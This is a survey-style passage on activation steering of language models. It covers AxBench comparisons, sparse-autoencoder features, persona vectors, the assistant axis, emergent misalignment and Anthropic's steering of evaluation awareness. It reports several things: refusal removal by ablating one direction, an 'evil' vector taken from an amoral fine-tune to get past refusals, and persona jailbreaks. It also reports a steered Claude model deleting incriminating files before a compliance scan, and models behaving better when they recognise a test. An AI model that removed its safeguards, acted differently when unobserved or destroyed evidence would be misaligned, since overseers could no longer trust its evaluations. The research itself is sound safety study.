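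Someone still has to assemble thousands of descriptions and train the hypernetwork before anyone can use it. Because the hypernetwork reads one model's activations, another model would presumably need its own. The vector also changes with the input, so checking it on a few prompts reveals less about its effect on others. FLAS, a 2026 successor that Yang and colleagues include in their tests, moves further from the fixed vector. It learns a velocity field, which gives a direction of movement at each point in activation space, depending on the concept.

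### Steering a few dimensions

In February 2026, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* proposed another way to address the weakness of the mean difference. Its method, AUSteer, uses no gradients. It changes at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations because, according to the paper, a full vector inevitably mixes helpful changes with useless and harmful ones.

To choose the numbers, the method compares each one across contrast pairs and counts how often it is higher in the positive example. Suppose the differences for one number are 10, −1, −1 and −1. The mean difference is 1.75, but three of the four pairs point the other way, so the method treats the number as one to reduce and gives it a score of 0.75. Counting signs keeps one extreme pair from deciding the result, and it puts layers with large and small activations on the same scale. The method then scales each selected number:

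x′ = x(1 + γ)

Here γ is the score times an overall strength, with a minus sign for numbers that are usually lower in positive examples.

To motivate its method, the paper steers single dimensions of one attention head in Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52 per cent correctly. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56 per cent with inference-time intervention and 73.70 per cent with a newer method, while steering only dimension 84 raised it to 74.53 per cent. That dimension was the best of about 32 the team tried, so some of its lead over the newer method may be luck. The paper reports that the full method, which selects dimensions by counting rather than by test results, also beat existing methods on reasoning, mathematics and free text.

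Unlike addition, scaling can move an activation towards the negative examples. If a number averages −1 in the positive examples and −3 in the negative ones, γ is positive because the positive average is higher. With a γ of 0.5, a new activation of −2 then becomes −3, the average of the negative examples.

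## Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, from 2025

By 2025 researchers had many ways to compute a steering vector, but most teams had tested theirs on only a handful of behaviours, often with data they had made for the purpose. Few had checked whether a vector could do anything better than prompting or a little fine-tuning.

Wehner and colleagues collected existing comparisons for their 2025 survey. They gave each paper one vote for each type of competing method, based on average results across tasks and using the best method of that type tested in the paper.

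| Steering compared with | Steering better | Equal | Steering worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 | 0 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Adjusting the output probabilities | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the votes come from papers that proposed a steering method. The count also gives a test of one behaviour the same weight as a test of hundreds, and it classes BiPO and representation fine-tuning as steering, although both involve training. Only seven papers compared how much steering and prompting damaged a model's other abilities. Steering did less damage in four and more in two. Prompting outperformed steering in the one comparison that Wehner and colleagues single out as thorough.

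### AxBench

Wu and colleagues made this comparison with AxBench, a benchmark they introduced alongside ReFT-r1 in January 2025. They took their concepts from a public list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, using 500 for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained it.

To test steering, the team drew ten general instructions per concept from an existing collection, so the concept usually had nothing to do with the request. The model answered each instruction in up to 128 tokens, at 14 different steering strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five gave the result. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is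 the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores the harmonic mean of those ratings, 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. If the last rating, for fluency, drops to 0, the score is 0, although the ordinary average would still be 1.33. A method can therefore average 0.24 by scoring 1.2 on one answer in five and 0 on the rest.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and the team put that prompt before the instruction. The fine-tuning baselines were trained on the 72 examples that contained the concept. They included LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and LoReFT, the flexible activation edit described in the last section.

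The table gives averages over the four sites. AUROC, the detection measure, is the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steered better than the SAE feature, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 94.5% |
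| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 81.8% |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 | 50.0% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 | 45.8% |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 | 34.3% |

The gap between prompting and ReFT-r1 depended heavily on model size, which the average does not show. On the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 at layer 10, not far behind prompting at 0.698. On the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers tested. The larger model followed written instructions much better, but ReFT-r1 showed no comparable improvement.

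### Good at reading, poor at steering

The mean difference and the probes matched ReFT-r1 at detecting concepts but were much worse at steering. A direction can track a concept without affecting the words the model produces.

Wu and colleagues also tried choosing each SAE feature by how well it detected the concept in the training examples. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Detection accuracy is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing a steering direction, though a direction chosen this way may work well in a monitor.

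### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature two directions. The encoder's direction measures how active the feature is on a token. The decoder's direction, d, is what the feature contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. To steer, a researcher finds a feature whose description matches the desired concept and adds a multiple of d, as in AxBench. The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means holding its activity at a fixed value α. If the researcher also keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, clamping amounts to:

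h′ = h + (α − a)d

Here a is the feature's normal activity on that token. With α at 100, clamping adds 97d on a token where the feature's activity is 3, and 100d where the feature is inactive. At high strengths, clamping is almost the same as adding a constant vector.

Once an autoencoder is trained, nobody has to collect examples for each new concept. The weak point is each feature's description, which a language model usually writes from texts that activate the feature. The description therefore covers what the feature detects, which may not match its effect on the output.

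*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed that what activates a feature can be very different from what the model writes when the feature is strengthened. One early-layer feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, strengthening a late-layer feature associated with "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

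To find features of the second kind, they listed the 20 tokens most closely associated with each feature's decoder direction. They then strengthened the feature while the model processed the neutral opening "In my experience," and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. Computing the resulting output score takes one forward pass per feature. High scores were rare in the first half of the network and common in the last third.

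On the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave AxBench steering scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own rerun without the filter gave 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering less than doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31. Each AxBench concept also belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature discards its concept, and the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other methods were tested on.

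Jørgensen and Hansen gave a more direct rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For every feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped both features with very low output scores and tags with too few posts, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

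On Gemma 2 9B, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which had scored around 0.6 on that model. They still scored below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The features came close to prompting when judged only on whether the concept appeared, so most of the gap came from relevance and fluency.

This makes a good case that AxBench underrated SAE features, but it doesn't show that they match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers, autoencoders and concepts, but took the LoRA score from the original paper. They also selected the best-matched features, whereas a user may need a concept that no feature matches well. Their criticism that AxBench applied a single strength to all features seems mistaken, because Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

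### Objections to the test

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list leans towards specific words and misses high-level abstractions, which may have especially disadvantaged SAE features. Most people who steer models want to change something broader, such as honesty or tone.

Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That helps explain the result, but it hardly matters to someone choosing a tool, since the chat model they want to control has had the same training. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that plainly contained the concept. In their small trial, students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

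*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addressed the choice of concepts with a benchmark, SteerEval. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with goals at three levels of detail. For example, the level 1 goal might be to show enthusiasm, the level 2 goal to show it through celebratory emphasis, and the level 3 goal to use the word "hooray". Each of the 72 goals has 70 training questions, and each question has two answers that differ as little as possible apart from the goal. These are proper contrast pairs, unlike the unmatched examples that put the mean difference at a disadvantage in AxBench.

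Xu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 4 each, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table averages this score over the three models and the three subject areas.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
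| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Mean difference | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

On broad goals, the mean difference scored within 0.06 of a plain prompt, and RePS, the preference-trained vector from the last section, scored slightly higher than the prompt. Adding three examples to the prompt put prompting clearly ahead again. On level 3, the mean difference failed almost completely. Increasing its strength rarely helped, even at strengths that made the rest of the answer worse.

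AxBench's emphasis on particular words therefore probably exaggerated prompting's lead. A simple vector can be expected to make a model friendlier nearly as well as a short instruction does, but prompting is the better way to get a particular phrase. SteerEval doesn't resolve the objection about small models, since its largest has 9 billion parameters. It also tests only single questions with one goal at a time.

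*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures, and also found that steering's success and its response to rising coefficients depended on the kind of behaviour. The separation between positive and negative activations didn't predict success, contrary to the result in Braun's thesis, so screening with d′ may not work across such different behaviours.

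### Imitating the prompt

In *Steer Like the LLM*, published in May 2026, Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte tried to learn from what prompts do inside the model. They ran the same text with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. Because an instruction affects some tokens much more than others, their replacement lets the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α max(0, h·w + b) z

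Here z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how much of it each token receives. The method adds 2αz if h·w + b is 2, and nothing if h·w + b is negative. Training adjusts z, w and b until the activations without the instruction resemble those with it. The strongest version does this at every layer.

The table gives AxBench steering scores at layer 20 of both models. The prompting, RePS and HyperSteer scores come from earlier papers.

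| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitation, same strength for every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Imitation, strength set by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The best imitation outscored the prompts in the benchmark. This may be partly because a stronger model wrote the training answers, so the method could learn from better examples than Gemma produced when prompted. The score rose because the answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant to the request.

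The lead on the larger model is only 0.045, and Heyman and Vandeputte did not remeasure the prompting score used in the comparison. When Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test at the same layer, the score changed by 0.10, so a lead this small could disappear in a rerun. The lead on the smaller model is more convincing.

Steering now has a stronger record against fine-tuning, at least when examples are scarce. LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.602 at these two sites, slightly above a single RePS vector on the small model and far below it on the larger one. Wehner and colleagues likewise found that steering did better in every comparison with fewer than 500 examples. Seventy-two examples are very few for fine-tuning, and these tests are little guide to how well it could perform with several thousand.

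### What a vector adds to a prompt

Steering vectors can be combined with prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections, on four models with up to 9 billion parameters. With the instruction in the prompt, the models complied 62 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a vector at one layer, with its strength set separately for each token, raised this to between 83 and 93 per cent. Coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. Wehner and colleagues found four papers that combined steering with another method of control, and in all four the combination worked better than either method alone.

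A vector can also produce behaviour that a model has learned not to show on request. An ordinary instruction rarely stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests, but Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in 13 models by removing one direction from each model's activations. This helps developers find out what a model could do without its safeguards, but it equally helps people who want to misuse an open model.

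Steering strength is easier to adjust gradually than the wording of a prompt, but this advantage is limited because the usable range still has to be found by trial. In SteerEval, moderate strengths gave the best results, and instruction-following and fluency declined at higher strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason, but they value it in research as a test of whether a feature's label is right. If strengthening a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes an effect of the feature. A prompt can't provide that evidence, because it changes many features at once.

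## Persona vectors, from 2025

Researchers can also use a prompt to build a steering vector. In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues published persona vectors, a method for turning a short description of a character trait into a steering vector with almost no manual work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training chat models, describes the method. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reuses the method for personality traits, gives the quantities involved.

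1. Give a large language model the name and description of a trait, such as sycophancy. It writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, 40 questions that should bring the trait out, and a scoring guide.
2. Put 20 of the questions to the model under study with each prompt. Five prompts and 20 questions give 100 combinations on each side.
3. Average the model's activations over all the tokens of each answer.
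4. Take the mean difference between answers that show the trait and answers that suppress it. This gives one candidate vector per layer.
5. Steer with the candidates and have GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. Keep the layer with the strongest effect. The other 20 questions serve for testing.

The user then adds a multiple of the vector at every generated token. In Lambert's illustration, a coefficient of 0.5 on the "evil" vector makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 produces suggestions of manipulation and deception, and 2.5 produces extreme content.

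The mean difference, the addition step and the opposed instructions all come from earlier work, but a language model now writes the prompts and questions, so a new trait requires a one-sentence description instead of a dataset. Contrastive activation addition takes activations from a single answer letter, and Zou and colleagues put the same text after both instructions. Persona vectors instead use answers the model wrote itself, which are closer to the free text people want to change. However, flattering answers may also be longer or livelier than blunt ones, and the mean difference will include those differences too.

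Choosing the layer and strength for steering still takes work. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried five layers and six strengths for each trait. On a single high-end graphics processor, each trait took about 10 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 13 hours for one with 20 billion.

### Reliance on a judge

A judge model scores the steered answers and often also selects the examples used to compute the vector. For instance, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses only answers that the judge rates as coherent and consistent with their instructions. If the judge rated cheerful answers as sycophantic, the vector would point towards cheerfulness and steering would still raise the scores.

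Several teams have checked whether the judge models' scores are reliable. Zeng and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings with human ratings. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their judge and people, and a second judge model supported their results. Zeng and colleagues had two judges score the same steered answers for three traits, and the two sets of scores rose and fell in similar ways. The effects are therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one judge. The weakest point is in Zeng and colleagues' main results, where gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, graded its own answers.

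### Which traits a vector can move

The early work covered a handful of traits in two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zeng and colleagues extended it to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points.

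| Kind of trait | Number | Steerable, Qwen3-8B | Natural, Qwen3-8B | Steerable, gpt-oss-20b | Natural, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| General | 19 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The largest gains were on traits that developers train models to avoid, such as exaggeration and hallucination. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and not on the defaults themselves. The difference in gains is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 93 can't gain 10 points. Feng and colleagues also subtracted vectors, and this lowered default traits such as "dependable", which fell from 93.5 to 68.9, and "calm", which fell from 96.1 to 54.8.

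Extraction fails if the model refuses to act out the trait. gpt-oss-20b refused when its instructions contained the word "evil", which left no positive examples. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a public version of the model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. At the best setting, the answers averaged 62 out of 100 for evil, but the scores varied greatly and some of the model's written reasoning still returned to a refusal. Refusing to write examples is therefore a weak barrier against anyone who can find a less restricted version of the model.

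Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona vectors form and compared their vectors with random ones, which Zeng and colleagues did not do. They extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Because an unfinished model can't follow a system prompt, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. They expressed each coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length, which makes strengths comparable between versions of the model.

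Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a vector can be far from the final direction and still work. Results varied by trait, and humour had barely become steerable when pretraining ended. The findings were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

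### Monitoring and data screening

Lambert explains that a persona vector can also predict how strongly an answer will show a trait, through its dot product with the activation at the last prompt token. An operator can therefore catch a shift in character before the model writes anything. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used such scores to show people how a system prompt would affect a chatbot's personality. The scores rose with the strength of the trait in the prompt. The paper suggests that refusals may have made some vectors less faithful by leaving fewer examples to compute them from.

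*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that vectors for personality traits detected those traits well but steered them less reliably. The steering effect depended heavily on context, and explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode it.

The same projection can screen training data. For each example, the researcher measures how much its activations differ from the base model's along the persona vector. If the example projects to 5 on the sycophancy vector and the base model to 1, the difference is 4, and training on the example may make the model more sycophantic. Lambert reports that this method catches examples that filters based on language models miss. He gives no figures for how many bad examples it catches or how many good ones it flags by mistake.

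### Steering during training

Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. One remedy is to subtract the unwanted trait's persona vector whenever the finished model runs. Chen and colleagues proposed another, preventative steering, which adds that vector during fine-tuning but not afterwards.

An idealised example shows the logic of adding the vector during training. Suppose that fitting the training data requires activations to move 3 units along the vector. Ordinary training changes the weights until they supply all 3. If the researcher adds 2 units during training, the weights need to supply only 1, so only that 1-unit shift remains once the vector is removed. If the researcher adds 4, the weights learn to move activations 1 unit in the opposite direction.

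Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two remedies. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because a model that has learned neither cannot distinguish a new fact from an invented one. Training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6 to 93 per cent. Both remedies could return hallucination to its original level, but subtracting the vector at run time cut accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent, while preventative steering, which is applied during training, left it at 79 per cent. Run-time steering also substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, while preventative steering preserved it.

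They then tried preventative steering on medical data that did not encourage any of the traits. MMLU scores hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. The idealised example predicts this overshoot. Less hallucination may be welcome, but the method also changes a model that had nothing to correct.

Steering vectors can also interfere with refusals, which MMLU does not measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models, each fine-tuned on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and how much of the trait remained at the highest coefficient. Without steering, fine-tuning brought both traits to between 89 and 100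 per cent.

| Trait and model | Harmful compliance, coefficient 0 | Harmful compliance, coefficient 3 | Trait remaining, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
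| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination. It strengthened refusals, though much of this may have been undoing damage, since the hallucination data had weakened them. With the sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with the unsafe prompts in another safety test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. MMLU scores never changed by more than 2.1 percentage points within a series of coefficients.

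These are single runs. Chen and Arditi brought hallucination down to its original level with a coefficient of 1.25, but most of it remained when Tang and colleagues used a coefficient of 3. Chen and Arditi steered every layer and Tang and colleagues steered only one, which probably explains much of the gap, but the training data also differed.

### Adding traits together

If traits are directions, adding two vectors should produce a character with both traits. Feng and colleagues tested this with the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality based on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They extracted a vector for each end of each trait, ten in all, and used them to steer a model as it responded to situations adapted from a personality questionnaire. A judge rated the responses on a five-point scale.

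Lambert reports that scores varied almost linearly with the coefficient for nine of the ten vectors when each was used alone. The effects were less even when vectors were added together. The sum of the "inventive" and "outgoing" vectors raised extraversion by 1.13 points but openness by only 0.20.

On a separate personality test with Llama 3 8B, the vectors averaged 9.60 out of 10, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 8.20 for activation addition. A prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, but one with a fuller description of the trait scored 9.43. Nearly all of the vectors' lead over the fuller prompt came from openness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues also report almost unchanged MMLU scores for a version that picks new coefficients for each message. That version picked coefficients near zero on MMLU questions, so the model was barely steered and the scores are weak evidence about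 steering's side effects.

Feng and colleagues describe the traits as approximately independent, but the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as clumsy. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found similar overlaps in four newer or larger models. In all four, the neuroticism vector pointed partly against the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion. *Personality Vector* (2025) used a related method that does its arithmetic on a model's weights, and found that subtracting a trait also made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

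Feng and colleagues reply that the secondary effects remain predictable. Zeng and colleagues tested addition more widely by steering Qwen3-8B with every pair of their 19 general traits. In 64 of the 171 pairs both traits came through, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell more than 20 points below their levels under separate steering. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. However, the test used the maximum coefficient for both vectors, a large combined push at one layer, and smaller coefficients might have avoided these failures.

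### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where a chat model's normal character lies among all the characters it can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all much larger than the models in the first persona vector experiments. For each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, they collected 1,200 answers, discarded those that a judge found out of character, and averaged the activations from the rest.

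Principal component analysis of these averages gave a very similar main direction in all three models. Fantastical characters lay at one end, and evaluators, consultants and the model's default character at the other. The team defined the assistant axis as a mean difference:

axis = average activation in default answers − average of the role vectors

Steering away from the assistant made the models adopt other identities more readily. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that work by assigning a persona.

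Models also drifted along the axis without a jailbreak attempt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the default when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Replies further from the assistant tended to be followed by more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

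To limit drift, the team introduced activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation has moved too far:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5, an activation that projects to 2 has 3v added to it, and one that projects to 6 is unchanged. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. The jailbreaks had succeeded at least 65 per cent of the time, so about a quarter or more still worked. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall. The team chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so performance may drop on new tasks.

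Later work has qualified the findings. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behaviour in much longer coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of its 23 models, so coding keeps a model in character less reliably than the short conversations suggested. *Social Priors* (2026) applied Qwen's published axis and capping settings to fine-tuned versions of the model, a rare case in this field of one group reusing another's finished vector. Fine-tuning had moved the models along the axis, but capping did not change the learned beliefs under study, which ruled out that movement as the explanation for them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds its own version of the axis and treats it as a measuring scale rather than the one true direction for the assistant.

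### Persona features in emergent misalignment

To find a persona vector, someone must first describe a trait. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead started with a change in behaviour and traced it to the character behind it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model malicious in general. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

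The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations to see which caused misalignment, and studied the ten with the strongest effect. The strongest of these responded to speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

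Their explanation is that the model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, including the rest of their behaviour. The finding that trait vectors form early in pretraining fits this account.

Activity in the toxic persona feature was also an early sign of misalignment. It rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. It took only 35 further training steps on correct health advice to bring malicious answers down to 0.5 per cent in a model misaligned by insecure code. Wang and colleagues caution that they already knew what behaviour to look for, and that a grader could spot it easily. A developer looking for an unknown fault would have a harder task.

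In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four open models. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models, and steering brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. Fine-tuning had also weakened features linked to safety and to the assistant's identity. The team searched a million web documents for text connected to the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

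## Steering in safety evaluations of frontier models, 2025 and 2026

Research on emergent misalignment used steering to study faults that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported using steering to check a model before release. The company was concerned about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Developers test a new model partly by placing it in staged situations that tempt it to do harm. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it otherwise would, so good test results may not carry over to real use. Evaluators can check whether the model's answers mention being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. They can also use steering, by finding a direction that represents being tested, subtracting it from the model's activations during the test, and measuring how the model's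 behaviour changes.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiment

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes one such experiment in detail.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, and compare its features in an early version of the model and the final one. On tests of misalignment, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had risen most. The team kept four features from this comparison and found six more by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model mentioned being tested.
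2. Make four more vectors from single contrast pairs, using the difference in activations at the last token. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI talking to a user.
3. Subtract one vector at a time at every token. The team tuned the strength by trial, looking for visible effects without serious damage to the text, and left garbled answers out of the results.
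4. Repeat the test with ten random features from the autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the chosen features.
5. Count how often the model mentions being tested and how often it takes a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence.

The table gives results for three sets of scenarios. The steered column covers the whole range of vectors, and the last column gives the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

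| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the invented temptations, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of them produced misaligned actions on none of the prompts or on 1 to 5 per cent of them. The random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the increase in misaligned actions probably wasn't an effect of just any strong disturbance.

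These controls matched the autoencoder features in kind and length, but not the contrast-pair vectors, whose lengths varied. A better control for those vectors would be a vector from a contrast pair on an unrelated subject. Later work on an open model used this kind of control.

In one scenario, the model could delete files that incriminated it before a compliance scan. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. With the testing vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model, unusually, deleted the files without reasoning about it, and Anthropic notes that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

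The same vectors had a larger effect on an earlier version of the model, sometimes raising its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. From this difference, Anthropic concludes that training had also improved the final version's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. In 50 longer conversations, another model tried to draw out bad behaviour, and subtracting two of the vectors increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The increase came mostly from the model going along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals.

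Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. It adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The figure of 8 to 9 per cent is the highest result from 14 vectors, on scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Nobody knows how completely that vector removed the model's recognition of the test or what else it changed.

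The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic used the activity of the four features to predict which of 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier version were misaligned. The predictions were better than chance but weak.

### Later system cards and outside evaluators

Anthropic used steering again in evaluating Claude Opus 4.6. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the model's February 2026 system card, which reports that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Another passage from the card, quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that one steering intervention raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Other vectors and random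 controls had much smaller effects.

Steering is still only one part of these assessments. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that mentions of testing had risen significantly and that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that effects on behaviour had so far been modest. For another 2026 study, Anthropic chose its main cases from transcripts where the model didn't mention being evaluated, and acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

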